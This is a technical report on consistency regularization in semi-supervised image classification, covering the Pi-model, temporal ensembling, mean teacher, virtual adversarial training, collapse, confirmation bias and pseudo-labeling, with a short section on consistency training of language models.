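# Consistency Regularization: From Semi-Supervised Learning to the Consistency Training of Language Models

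## Learning from unlabeled data and the idea of stable predictions

Consistency regularization is a way of training a machine-learning model on unlabeled examples, which come without the right answer. The model processes two versions of the same input, such as a photograph and a slightly rotated copy, and training penalizes any difference between the two outputs. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after it is rotated, so the outputs should match even when the right answer is unknown. Researchers developed the method between about 2014 and 2021 to classify images and texts, and they used it alongside a small set of labeled examples. Since 2022, others have applied the idea to language models, mostly without any labeled examples. This report calls that later use consistency training.

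### Labels, probabilities and loss

A classifier is a function $f_\theta$ that takes an input $x$, such as an image, and returns one probability for each of $C$ possible classes. Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights, often millions of numbers. With two classes, cat and dog, the output for an image might be (0.8, 0.2).

A labeled example is an input together with its correct class $y$, and an unlabeled example is an input alone. Supervised training uses labeled examples and measures the model's loss on each with cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct class. If the image above shows a cat, the loss is $-\ln 0.8 \approx 0.22$, and if it shows a dog, the loss is $-\ln 0.2 \approx 1.61$. The loss is zero only when the model gives the correct class a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability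 approaches zero. Training then computes the gradient (the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest), takes a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats this many thousands of times.

Labeled data is harder to obtain than unlabeled data. In medicine, labeling a single scan may take several experts a good deal of time, while unlabeled scans accumulate with no extra effort. Semi-supervised learning uses both kinds of example together. In *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Ouali, Hudelot and Tami (2020) estimate that labeled examples typically make up 1 to 10% of the data. In most experiments, researchers simulate this shortage by hiding most of the labels in a fully labeled dataset. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) did this with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in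 ten classes, keeping the labels of 4,000 training images and discarding those of 41,000 others.

### Why an unlabeled image can help

Unlabeled images can help a learner learn to label images. Suppose each image is a dot on a sheet of paper, and the dots form two separate clouds, with cats on the left and dogs on the right. Only one dot in each cloud is labeled. A learner that sees only those two dots could draw the boundary almost anywhere between them, and many of the possible boundaries would cut through a cloud. If it also sees the unlabeled dots, it can find the empty strip between the clouds, which is the natural place for the boundary.

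The standard version of this picture uses two interlocking crescents, the "two moons", that no straight line can separate. Ouali and colleagues draw it with three labeled dots per crescent. In a similar figure by Oliver and colleagues, a small network trained only on the labeled dots produces a boundary that doesn't follow the shape of the crescents. When a consistency loss is added, the same network produces a boundary that follows the curved gap between them.

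The argument rests on two assumptions. The *smoothness assumption* is that if two inputs are close together in a region dense with data, their correct outputs are close too. The *cluster assumption* is that inputs in the same cluster probably belong to the same class, which amounts to expecting the boundary between classes to run where data are sparse. Either assumption can be false for a given dataset. Unlabeled inputs provide information only about how inputs are distributed, so they help only when that distribution is related to the labels. *Density-sensitive semisupervised inference* (2012) makes this point with its own two-cluster example. If the task on our sheet of paper were to separate the upper half from the lower half, the correct boundary would cut through both clouds, and the gap between them would be misleading.

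Yang, Song and colleagues (2021) warn in *A Survey on Deep Semi-supervised Learning* that when the assumptions fail, a model trained with unlabeled data may be less accurate than one trained on the labeled examples alone. Oliver and colleagues found that accuracy could drop sharply when the unlabeled images came from different classes than the labeled ones, which is likely when people collect unlabeled images in bulk.

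### The objective

Consistency regularization turns the cluster assumption into something a computer can minimize. Most of the semi-supervised methods in this literature are variants of one loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac{1}{|D_L|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_L}-\ln f_\theta(x)_y\;+\;\lambda\,\frac{1}{|D_U|}\sum_{x\in D_U}d\big(f_\theta(x'),f_\theta(x'')\big)$$

Here $D_L$ is the set of labeled examples, $D_U$ is the set of unlabeled ones, and $|D_L|$ and $|D_U|$ are their sizes. The first term is the average cross-entropy, where $f_\theta(x)_y$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. The second term is the consistency loss, where $x'$ and $x''$ are two versions of the same unlabeled input. At least one version has a perturbation, also called an augmentation, which is a change to the input or to random noise inside the network that should not change the correct answer. The function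 $d$ measures the distance between two outputs, and $\lambda \ge 0$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first.

Common choices for $d$ are the mean squared difference and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For the outputs (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4), the mean squared difference is $(0.2^2+0.2^2)/2 = 0.04$ and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is $0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.6}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.4}\approx 0.09$. Both are zero when the outputs are identical and positive otherwise.

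A dot well inside the cat region stays there after a small nudge, so its two outputs agree and it adds nothing to the consistency loss. A dot next to the boundary may cross it, which increases the loss. Many unlabeled dots lie next to the boundary if it runs through a cloud, but almost none do if it runs through the empty strip. Gradient steps on the consistency loss therefore tend to push the boundary out of the clouds.

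Human knowledge enters the second term through the choice of perturbation, because someone has to know which changes don't change the correct label. Mirroring a photograph of a cat or dog doesn't change which animal it shows, but mirroring a letter b makes it look like a d.

### Teacher, student and target

If the loss above uses a squared distance, a plain gradient step pulls both outputs, (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4), toward each other. Many methods instead train one output toward the other. One copy of the model, the *teacher*, processes one version of the input, and its output becomes the *target*. The other copy, the *student*, processes the other version and is trained to bring its output closer to the target. The two copies can share the same weights, or the teacher can be an average of earlier students. Yang and colleagues write the consistency loss as a distance between the student's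 prediction and a target $\mathcal{T}_x$, and distinguish the methods by where $\mathcal{T}_x$ comes from.

A *stop-gradient* keeps the target fixed by treating it as a constant when the gradient is computed, even though the same network just produced it. This changes the direction of the training step but not the value of the loss, so the target stays at 0.8 and the prediction of 0.6 rises toward it. Laine and Aila (2016), in *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, described much the same arrangement in two phases. The network first records its predictions on the training set without updating its weights, then trains on those predictions under new perturbations. Unless the teacher is permanently frozen, the target is fixed only temporarily, because later targets come from a network that training has already changed.

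A *pseudo-label* is a model's own prediction used as if it were the true label. This usually means keeping only the most probable class, so (0.8, 0.2) becomes "cat" and the student is trained with ordinary cross-entropy on "cat". If the student also outputs (0.8, 0.2), a soft target would leave it unchanged, because the distance between them is zero. Its cross-entropy on the pseudo-label is still 0.22, so training pushes the probability of "cat" up toward 1. This helps if the picture shows a cat, but if it shows a dog, the model becomes more confident in its own mistake, a problem that researchers in this area call confirmation bias.

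### The constant answer

A defect of the consistency loss is that a model can minimize it while ignoring its input. If the model returns the same probabilities $c$ for every input, then $d(f_\theta(x'),f_\theta(x''))=d(c,c)=0$ for every $x$, whatever $c$ is. Since $d$ is never negative, no model can do better.

Constant models are not the only wrong models that can have zero consistency loss. If the perturbations never move a dot across the gap between the two clouds, four confident ways of classifying the clouds all have a consistency loss of zero: the correct one, the one with cat and dog swapped, cat everywhere, and dog everywhere. Training therefore needs another source of information about which classification is correct. In semi-supervised learning, the labeled examples provide it through the first term of the objective. With one labeled dot in each cloud, the correct classification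 has a cross-entropy near zero, the swapped one has a very large cross-entropy, and the best constant prediction, (0.5, 0.5), has a cross-entropy of $\ln 2\approx 0.69$ per dot.

Sajjadi, Javanmardi and Tasdizen (2016), in *Regularization With Stochastic Transformations and Perturbations for Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, observed that their agreement loss permits trivial solutions when used without labels. They added a second label-free loss that favors outputs with one probability near 1 and the others near 0. This rules out predicting (0.5, 0.5) for every image, but predicting "cat" for every image still satisfies both losses perfectly, so labels are still needed to prevent it.

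Real training can reach the constant answer, as Chen and He (2020) showed in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*. They trained a network without labels on photographs from ImageNet, a large collection in 1,000 classes. The network turned two randomly altered views of each photograph into two lists of numbers, and the loss fell as the lists became more similar, to a minimum of −1. Without a stop-gradient, the loss reached −1 almost immediately and the network gave the same output for every photograph. A simple classifier trained afterwards on those outputs was 0.1% accurate, no better than guessing. With the stop-gradient and everything else unchanged, it was 67.7% accurate.

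The constant answer still minimizes the loss with the stop-gradient in place, but training takes a different path. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) isolates this change in a small linear system, where the stop-gradient removes the terms through which each side of the comparison feeds back on the other. Chen and He also needed a predictor, a small extra network on the student's side. When they removed it and kept the stop-gradient, accuracy was again 0.1%. In their setup, each view takes a turn as the target, and without the predictor the updates from the two turns add up to a step in the same direction as one taken without the stop-gradient.

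More recent work on label-free training supports this conclusion. *ZeroSiam* (2025) describes a method for adapting an already trained image classifier to corrupted test images as they arrive. Removing the stop-gradient cut the method's average accuracy from 51.6% to 20.5%. Without it, the label-free updates badly damaged classifiers that had started out competent.

Labeled examples do not guarantee that a network trained with a consistency loss will learn to classify anything. Laine and Aila found that if they raised the weight of this loss too quickly, the network easily got stuck in a "degenerate solution" that classified nothing meaningfully. They therefore started the weight at zero and raised it over the first 80 passes through the training data.

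*An Empirical Study of the Collapsing Problem in Semi-Supervised 2D Human Pose* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes a more severe case. The network locates body joints in a photograph by giving every pixel a score for each joint, and nearly all pixels are background. Trained with 1,000 labeled images and a consistency loss on unlabeled ones, the network began within a few iterations to classify every pixel of the unlabeled images as background, and accuracy on held-out images fell to 0.9%. Its performance on the labeled images kept improving, so the labels prevented collapse only on the images that had them. Lowering $\lambda$ slowed the collapse but did not stop it, and even with 118,000 labels the network did worse than one trained without unlabeled images.

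Xie and colleagues attributed this to class imbalance. When the network's predictions for two versions of a pixel disagree and training moves them toward each other, the result favors the common class over the rare one. They therefore used the prediction on a mildly altered image, where the network is more accurate, as the teacher for a heavily altered copy, and applied a stop-gradient to the teacher. Neither the stop-gradient nor the unequal alterations worked alone.

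### Language models

A language model works on text cut into small pieces called tokens. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, which makes it a classifier with many thousands of classes. The text a user supplies is called the *prompt*. To produce a response, the system draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats, so the same prompt can yield different responses.

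*Fine-tuning* is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. In its simplest form, each prompt has a target response, and the loss is the cross-entropy on each token of that target. A target written by the model itself is a pseudo-label many tokens long. In *reinforcement learning*, the model samples several responses without a target text, a procedure assigns each a numerical reward, and training makes the high-reward responses more probable.

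Consistency training of language models can run without any human-supplied answers. In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), for example, the model learns to give the same response whether or not the prompt contains a cue that should not matter. The objective then has no supervised term, yet a model that replies "I don't know" to every prompt is still perfectly consistent. The model's prior learning is the main safeguard against that outcome, along with the choice of targets or rewards. An image classifier trained from scratch on 4,000 labels has no comparable prior knowledge, so warnings from earlier semi-supervised work may matter less for language models. They may also matter more, because no labeled example remains in the loss to contradict a confident mistake.

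## From random noise to averaged teachers, 2014–2017

### Agreement under random noise

The first consistency losses for deep networks grew out of *dropout*, a technique for supervised training. Dropout sets a random selection of a network's internal units to zero at every training step, so that no unit can depend too heavily on a few others. A network trained with dropout alone cannot learn from unlabeled images, because training still has to compare the noisy prediction with a correct label.

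Bachman, Alsharif and Precup (2014), in *Learning with Pseudo-Ensembles*, compared the noisy network with itself instead. They treated each noisy version as a "child" of the noise-free parent network, and called the whole collection a pseudo-ensemble because the children share the parent's weights. An ordinary ensemble is a group of separately trained networks, and its average prediction is most useful when the members make different mistakes. The pseudo-ensemble penalty works the other way and pushes the children to behave alike:

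$$\mathcal{R}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\sum_{i=2}^{d}\lambda_i\,\mathcal{V}_i\big(f^i_\theta(x),\,f^i_\theta(x;\xi)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\xi$ is one random draw of noise, $f^i_\theta$ is the activity of layer $i$ of $d$, $\mathcal{V}_i$ measures the difference between two activities, and $\lambda_i$ sets how much layer $i$ counts. In practice they compared two random children rather than a child and its parent.

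On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, standard dropout with all the labels gave an error of 1.05%. Bachman and colleagues got 1.08% when they computed the classification loss only on the noise-free parent and used noise only in the penalty. Most of the benefit of dropout therefore seemed not to depend on computing the classification loss on noisy networks. Because the penalty doesn't use labels, it could be applied unchanged to unlabeled digits.

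Sajjadi and colleagues applied the same idea only to the final output. They passed each image through the network $n$ times, with different alterations and dropout, and penalized the squared distance between every pair of the $n$ outputs. The amount of computation rises with $n$, which is one reason the next method used two passes.

### One update of the Pi-model

The Pi-model of Laine and Aila is the case $n=2$. One update on CIFAR-10, with 4,000 labels among 50,000 training images, goes like this:

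1. Draw 100 training images at random. About eight of them have labels.
2. Make two altered copies of each image by shifting it up to two pixels and adding a little random noise. Both copies get the same random mirror flip, because independent flips made the error about half a point worse.
3. Run the network on each copy with a fresh dropout pattern. Image $i$ now has two outputs, $z_i$ and $\tilde z_i$.
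4. Compute the loss below, where $p_i$ is the probability that $z_i$ gives to the correct class of a labeled image, and $\delta_i$ is the mean squared difference between $z_i$ and $\tilde z_i$.
5. Take one gradient step on the weights, and start again with the next 100 images.

$$\frac{1}{100}\Big(\sum_{\text{labeled } i}-\ln p_i\;+\;w(t)\sum_{\text{all } i}\delta_i\Big)$$

The second sum includes the labeled images too. There is no stop-gradient, so each of the two outputs moves toward the other.

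The weight at epoch $t$ (an epoch is one pass through the training images) is $w(t)=w_{\max}\frac{M}{N}\exp[-5(1-T)^2]$, where $M/N$ is the share of images with labels and $T$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first 80 epochs. With the published setting $w_{\max}=100$, the final weight on CIFAR-10 is $100\times 0.08=8$. The weight starts at about 0.05, reaches only 0.5 after 20 epochs and 2.3 after 40, and then climbs quickly to 8.

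The slow start matters because an untrained network's outputs reflect its random initial weights and contain almost no information about what is in the picture. Making two such outputs agree teaches the network nothing about cats or dogs and can push it toward giving every image the same answer. With a small initial weight on the consistency loss, the network first learns some differences between the classes from the labeled images, and the consistency loss can then extend them to the unlabeled images.

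Laine and Aila reported an error of 12.36% on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, against 34.85% for the same network trained on the labeled images alone. When all 50,000 images had labels, the method still reduced the error slightly, from 6.05% to 5.56%.

### Temporal ensembling

Each target in the Pi-model comes from a single pass with a single draw of noise, so it can change a good deal from one step to the next. Laine and Aila's second method, temporal ensembling, replaces it with a running average of the network's past predictions for that image. After every epoch, the method updates a stored vector $Z_i$ and computes the next target from it:

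$$Z_i\leftarrow \alpha Z_i+(1-\alpha)z_i,\qquad \tilde z_i=\frac{Z_i}{1-\alpha^t}$$

They used $\alpha=0.6$, so the latest prediction counts for 40% of $Z_i$, the one before it for 24% and the one before that for 14.4%. The division corrects for $Z_i$ starting at zero. After the first epoch $Z_i$ is $0.4z_i$, and dividing by $1-0.6$ gives $z_i$.

The network now processes each image once per epoch instead of twice, which makes training about twice as fast. On CIFAR-10 the error was 12.16%, too close to the Pi-model's 12.36% to be a clear gain given the spread between runs. The gain was clearer on SVHN (Street View House Numbers), a set of small photographs of digits, where the error with 500 labels fell from 6.65% to 5.12%.

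Laine and Aila also trained on SVHN after replacing some of the labels with random ones. Ordinary supervised training became much less accurate, but temporal ensembling lost almost no accuracy when half the labels were random and stayed above 90% when 80% were. Their explanation was that the consistency loss groups similar images into clusters, and within each cluster the correct labels still outnumber any one kind of wrong label. To get this result at the higher noise levels, they raised $w_{\max}$ to 3,000, from 30 in most of their other runs. At that weight, a few wrong labels can hardly change the network's prediction for a cluster, but a few correct labels can hardly fix a wrong prediction either.

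### Mean teacher

In temporal ensembling, an image's target changes only once per epoch. That is every 500 steps on CIFAR-10 with batches of 100, and less often on larger datasets. If images arrive in a stream and never repeat, there are no earlier predictions to average.

Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, averaged the network's weights instead of its predictions. The student has weights $\theta_t$ at step $t$, and the teacher is a second copy of the network with weights

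$$\theta'_t=\alpha\,\theta'_{t-1}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_t$$

At each step, the student and teacher process the same images under different noise. The student's loss is the usual cross-entropy on labeled images plus the squared distance between its outputs and the teacher's, with a stop-gradient on the teacher. After the student's gradient step, the formula moves the teacher's weights slightly toward the student's.

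The number $\alpha$, called the decay, sets how slowly the teacher's weights follow the student's. Suppose one of the student's weights jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there. With a decay of 0.99, the teacher's copy of that weight is 0.01 after one step, 0.10 after ten and 0.63 after a hundred, and it passes one half at step 69. With a decay of 0.999, it passes one half at step 693. Over one CIFAR-10 epoch of 500 steps, a teacher with a decay of 0.999 takes in 39% of the change, close to the 40% that temporal ensembling takes in with its setting of 0.6. The two methods can therefore average over about equally long periods, but a mean teacher updates after every step, and each update affects its predictions for all images at once.

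On SVHN, Tarvainen and Valpola set the decay of the teacher's moving average to 0.99 for the first 40,000 steps and 0.999 afterwards. The student improves quickly at first, so its early, inaccurate weights should soon count for little in the average. Later the student changes less, and averaging over more steps is a net benefit.

The mean teacher helped most when labels were scarce. With 250 labels on SVHN, the error was 27.77% for supervised training, 9.69% for the paper's version of the Pi-model and 4.35% for the mean teacher. With 1,000 labels, the Pi-model's error was 4.95% and the mean teacher's was 3.95%. With all 73,257 labels, both were 2.50%. With only 500 labels but 500,000 extra unlabeled digits, the mean teacher reached 2.46%, about as good as with full labeling of the original set.

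On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the mean teacher had an error rate of 12.31%, no better than the 12.16% that Laine and Aila had published for temporal ensembling. Differences of this size between papers mean little, since Tarvainen and Valpola's own version of the Pi-model had an error rate of 13.20%, against 12.36% in the original paper. Switching to a larger, more modern network made far more difference, cutting the mean teacher's error rate to 6.28%.

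### The first warning about confirmation bias

Tarvainen and Valpola pointed out that when a model produces its own targets, some will be wrong. If the model's targets get too much weight, they wrote, "the cost of inconsistency outweighs that of misclassification, preventing the learning of new information". They called this confirmation bias.

A small calculation shows how the weight decides the matter. Suppose an unlabeled dog looks so much like a labeled one that the network gives both the same probability $p$ of "dog". The teacher wrongly gives the unlabeled dog a target of 0.8 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog". With a consistency weight of $\lambda$, the two losses together are

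$$-\ln p+\lambda\,(p-0.2)^2$$

For $\lambda=1$ the minimum lies at $p\approx 0.81$, so the label outweighs the wrong target and the network classifies both animals as dogs. For $\lambda=10$ it lies at $p\approx 0.34$, so the network still classifies both as cats. But the student has moved from 0.2 to 0.34, and a mean teacher will eventually follow it, so the mistake can fade with time. The teacher follows slowly, though, if it averages the student's weights over many training steps. If there is no labeled dog nearby, there may be nothing to correct the wrong target.

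The paper supported this warning with an argument and a sketch, and measurements came only later, from work on pseudo-labels. The paper still organized its account of the field around the warning. Tarvainen and Valpola saw that they could get better targets either by choosing the perturbation more carefully or by choosing a better teacher than the current student, and they took the second approach.

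Two of their side experiments relate to the same hazard. In one, they gave the network two output layers, trained one on labels and the other on consistency, and added a penalty to keep the two similar. With a moderate penalty, the consistency weight no longer needed to be ramped up slowly. When the penalty was too weak, the method performed badly, presumably because little of what the consistency output learned reached the classification output. In the other experiment, they compared distance measures and found that squared error worked better than Kullback–Leibler divergence. They suggested that squared error discounts the teacher's confidence, which is often too high, but they did not test this.

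### Why averaging helps

Two networks trained from different random starts can solve the same task with quite different weights, so there is no reason to expect the average of their weights to work. *There Are Many Consistent Explanations of Unlabeled Data* (Athiwaratkun, Finzi and colleagues, 2018) examined why averaging works for snapshots from a single training run, and why it works especially well with a consistency loss.

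They trained on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels and compared each network's predictions at epochs 170 and 180, near the end of training. The two snapshots disagreed on the class of 3.9% of the test images under purely supervised training, 6.1% with the mean teacher, and 7.1% with the Pi-model. The gradient of the consistency loss also stayed large to the end, so the weights kept changing by large amounts. Training was still moving among many solutions that fit the labels about equally well but disagreed on several percent of the images.

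These snapshots lie in a wide region of weight space where the error is low and roughly bowl-shaped. In a space with millions of dimensions, almost all the volume of such a region is near its edge, so any snapshot is almost certainly near the edge too. The average of several snapshots is closer to the middle. Averaging the weights of two snapshots cut the error by 1.2 percentage points compared with their mean error. Averaging their predictions cut it by 0.9 points and required running both networks.

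Athiwaratkun and colleagues then averaged many snapshots from late in training, repeatedly raising and lowering the step size to keep the snapshots far apart. They used this average only as the final model, so it did not influence training. By averaging snapshots of a Pi-model, they lowered the best error on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels from the mean teacher's 6.28% to 5.0%. The averaged Pi-model also did better than an averaged mean teacher on the same kind of network.

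On SVHN with 250 labels, the averaged teacher improved training itself by providing better targets. Tarvainen and Valpola used averaged weights when they tested all their models, including the Pi-model, so averaging the final model does not explain why the Pi-model's error rate was 9.69% and the mean teacher's was 4.35%. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, there was less room for the averaged teacher to improve training.

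Averaging can only cancel mistakes that change from one snapshot to the next. If the network calls a certain dog a cat at epoch 170 and a frog at epoch 180, an average over many epochs may still get it right, but not if every snapshot calls it a cat. A mean teacher therefore makes the targets less noisy but does little to correct errors that the student makes consistently.

### Virtual adversarial training

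*Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) improved the perturbation instead of the teacher. A network's prediction can be stable under random noise and still change after a tiny perturbation in one particular direction. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a random perturbation has on average only 1/3,072 of its squared length in any given direction. Random noise therefore hardly tests the direction in which the network is most fragile.

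Virtual adversarial training looks for that direction and uses it. For an image $x$, labeled or not, the loss is

$$D\big[p(y|x,\hat\theta),\,p(y|x+r_{\text{adv}},\theta)\big],\qquad r_{\text{adv}}=\underset{\|r\|\le\epsilon}{\arg\max}\;D\big[p(y|x,\hat\theta),\,p(y|x+r,\hat\theta)\big]$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\epsilon$ limits the size of the perturbation $r$, and $\hat\theta$ stands for the current weights, treated as fixed. The prediction on the clean image is the target, and the student has to match it on the worst nearby image. Earlier adversarial training searched for the perturbation that most damaged the prediction of the *correct* label. Here the network's own prediction takes the place of that label, which is why the method is "virtual" and why it works on unlabeled images.

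The search looks expensive, but a shortcut makes it cheap. At $r=0$ the two predictions are identical and $D$ is at its minimum, so the gradient there is zero and gives no direction. The shortcut is to take a minute step away from $x$ in a random direction $d$ and compute the gradient of $D$ with respect to the perturbation at that point:

$$g=\nabla_r D\big[p(y|x,\hat\theta),\,p(y|x+r,\hat\theta)\big]\Big|_{r=\xi d},\qquad r_{\text{adv}}\approx\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}$$

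with $\xi=10^{-6}$. Near its minimum $D$ is approximately $\frac{1}{2}r^{\top}Hr$, where $H$ is a matrix of second derivatives, so this gradient is proportional to $Hd$. Multiplying by $H$ stretches the part of $d$ that lies along the most sensitive direction more than any other part. Repeating the step would bring $d$ closer still to that direction, but one round was enough in practice. On CIFAR-10, one, two and four rounds gave errors of 14.18%, 14.19% and 14.25%. The whole procedure costs at most three times as much as ordinary training.

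Miyato and colleagues compared the method with an otherwise identical one that used random perturbations. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels and no image augmentation, the error was 18.56% with random perturbations and 14.87% with adversarial ones. On MNIST with 100 labels, the errors were 6.81% and 1.36%, respectively, compared with 5.21% for the earlier pseudo-ensemble penalty. Random perturbations also make the gradients noisier, which might have explained the gap. Miyato's group tested this on fully labeled MNIST by averaging the gradients from nine random perturbations at every step, but random perturbations still did worse.

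Athiwaratkun and colleagues showed that, for very small random noise, the consistency loss amounts to a penalty on the network's squared sensitivity summed over all directions. The adversarial version instead concentrates on the direction where sensitivity is greatest.

With shifts and mirror flips added, virtual adversarial training reached a test error of 11.36% on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels. Adding another loss, *entropy minimization*, lowered the error to 10.55%. This loss, $-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$ for a prediction $p$, falls as the prediction becomes more confident, whichever class is predicted. It can fail badly when used alone. On the two interlocking crescents, Oliver and colleagues found that it made the network extremely confident at every point, with a boundary that wound between individual dots and cut through the crescents.

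Virtual adversarial training does not require the user to list changes that preserve the label, because the only requirement is that the perturbation be small. But at the value of $\epsilon$ that worked best on CIFAR-10, the perturbations were large enough to make the images almost unrecognizable.

The method also doesn't make the target more accurate. If the network mistakes a dog for a cat, training teaches it to make the same mistake on the worst nearby image. Miyato and colleagues justified using the current prediction in place of the truth by arguing that the two should be close when there are many labeled examples, but semi-supervised learning is for cases where there are few.

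### Testing the gains against stronger baselines

The papers published by 2018 had each used their own code, training settings and supervised baseline, so their error rates, which made unlabeled data look very valuable, were hard to compare. Laine and Aila reported a supervised error of 34.85% on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels. Tarvainen and Valpola reported 20.66% with what was supposed to be the same network. Sajjadi and colleagues, who used much heavier image alterations and a different network, started from 13.60% and reduced it only to 11.29%.

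Oliver and colleagues reimplemented the methods on one standard network, a 28-layer Wide ResNet, and automatically tuned each method and the supervised baseline with 1,000 trials each. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels. Arrows run from the error rate with supervised training to the rate with unlabeled images added.

| Method | Original paper | Oliver and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
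| Pi-model | 34.85% → 12.36% | 20.26% → 16.37% |
| Mean teacher | 20.66% → 12.31% | 20.26% → 15.87% |
| Virtual adversarial training | 11.36% (no baseline) | 20.26% → 13.86% |
| The same with entropy minimization | 10.55% (no baseline) | 20.26% → 13.13% |

The Pi-model's gain shrank from 22.5 percentage points to 3.9, and much of the difference came from the better baseline. The mean teacher's gain also shrank, from 8.4 points to 4.4, but its two baselines are nearly identical, so the drop reflects a higher error with unlabeled images. Oliver and colleagues' network had about half as many parameters as most of the earlier ones, which may account for part of that higher error. On SVHN with 1,000 labels, the gains shrank less. The supervised error of 12.83% fell to 7.19% with the Pi-model and 5.65% with the mean teacher.

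They then trained a larger, heavily regularized network on only the 4,000 labeled images. Its error was 13.4%, about the same as the best semi-supervised result on the smaller network, though they acknowledged that comparing different networks this way is unfair. Tarvainen and Valpola got 6.28% with a network from the same family of large networks, so unlabeled images probably still cut the error of such networks roughly in half, although the two groups trained theirs differently.

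Pre-training was a stronger baseline. Oliver and colleagues trained their standard network on a labelled, shrunken version of ImageNet, then fine-tuned it on the 4,000 CIFAR-10 images. The error was 12.09%, lower than any semi-supervised method achieved with that network, and 12.91% after they removed the 252 ImageNet classes that resembled CIFAR-10's. The same approach gave no convincing results on SVHN, so it depends on having a related dataset.

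The earlier evidence was also weakened by how the methods were tuned. Researchers usually chose settings such as the consistency weight using a separate labeled validation set. For SVHN, this set had about 7,000 images, compared with 1,000 labeled images for training. Anyone who had those extra labels in practice would train on them. Oliver and colleagues estimated that measuring an error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes nearly 20,000 labeled examples. When they cut the validation set to a tenth of the size of the labeled training set, they could no longer tell the methods apart. Tarvainen and Valpola had found that good values of the consistency weight spanned only about a factor of ten and that performance fell quickly outside that range. Someone with few labels therefore has little way to check whether the weight is too high, which is when Tarvainen and Valpola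 expected confirmation bias.

The last experiment varied which classes the unlabeled images came from. Oliver and colleagues trained networks to distinguish CIFAR-10's six animal classes, with 400 labeled images of each. The unlabeled images came from four classes, and the number of those that were among the six animals ranged from four to zero. At zero, the unlabeled images showed only airplanes, cars, ships and trucks. As the mismatch grew, every method's error rose, in some cases above the error with no unlabeled images at all. Oliver and colleagues did not retune the methods for this test and noted that doing so might narrow the gap.

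Laine and Aila had seen something different on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. When they added 500,000 random photographs, most of which belonged to none of the hundred classes, the error of temporal ensembling fell from 26.30% to 23.62%. Restricting the extra photographs to the hundred classes did not help further. But they had labels for all 50,000 of the original training images, whereas Oliver and colleagues had 2,400. No output is correct for a photograph of a truck when the only choices are six animals, and having fewer labels does less to stop a network from fitting whichever animal it happens to predict.

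## Pseudo-labels and the problem of confirmation bias, 2013–2020

Confirmation bias is easiest to follow in pseudo-labeling, where a model trains directly on its own guesses.

### Lee's method

Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, proposed a very simple version for deep networks. At every training step, the network gives each image in an unlabeled batch its most probable class as a pseudo-label, then trains on that batch together with a batch of labeled images. For a network whose outputs sum to one, the loss is

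$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labeled}}-\ln f_\theta(x)_y\;+\;\alpha(t)\,\frac{1}{n'}\sum_{\text{unlabeled}}-\ln f_\theta(x)_{\hat y},\qquad \hat y=\arg\max_k f_\theta(x)_k$$

where $n=32$ and $n'=256$ are the batch sizes. The weight $\alpha(t)$ stays at zero for the first 100 epochs, then climbs steadily to 3 at epoch 600. Lee warned that too high a weight disturbs learning even on the labeled images, and hoped that a slow rise would bring the pseudo-labels close to the true labels.

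On MNIST, pseudo-labels cut the test error from 21.89% to 16.15% with 100 labels, and from 3.72% to 2.80% with 3,000. When Lee first pre-trained the network, without labels, to reconstruct digits from damaged copies, the error with 100 labels fell to 10.49%. Better early pseudo-labels may explain part of that gain, but Lee did not report results for a pre-trained network without pseudo-labels, so the results do not rule out that pre-training helped on its own. Lee also used 1,000 further labeled digits to choose some of the settings, ten times as many as the network trained on in the 100-label experiment.

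Lee justified the method by linking it to entropy minimization, a loss that rewards confident predictions. Grandvalet and Bengio had introduced that loss for semi-supervised learning in their 2004 paper *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*. They assumed that the classes overlap little, so a good classifier's predictions should rarely be uncertain. They treated self-training, in which a model adds its own confident labels to the training data, as a special case of their objective with the entropy weight fixed at 1. They also suggested raising the weight slowly, as Lee later did.

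Lee's measurements fit this account. After training with 600 labels, the average entropy of the predictions on unlabeled digits was 0.0349 without pseudo-labels and 0.0067 with them. But low-entropy predictions can be wrong, and the network trained with pseudo-labels still misclassified 5.03% of the test digits.

Grandvalet and Bengio had tested their method on data that violated its assumption, drawing inputs from two clusters but placing the true boundary through the middle of both. The method did about as well as training on the labels alone, because they used labeled examples to choose how much weight to give the entropy of predictions on unlabeled data, and the chosen weight was close to zero. A competing method that modeled the clusters directly got steadily worse as they added unlabeled data.

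### How a mistake feeds itself

Suppose a network looks at an unlabeled dog and gives "cat" a probability of 0.60. With two classes, this probability depends on a single number, the *logit* $z$, through $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. A probability of 0.60 corresponds to $z\approx 0.41$. If the target probability for "cat" is $q$, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to $z$ is $p-q$, so a gradient step of size 1 changes the logit to

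$$z+(q-p)$$

A hard pseudo-label sets $q=1$. The first step therefore adds 0.40 to the logit, and the probability of "cat" rises to 0.69. The network classifies the dog again, gets "cat" again, and takes another step. Its confidence rises from 0.60 to 0.69, 0.75, and then 0.80, and passes 0.90 at the ninth step, even though the network has received no new information about the picture.

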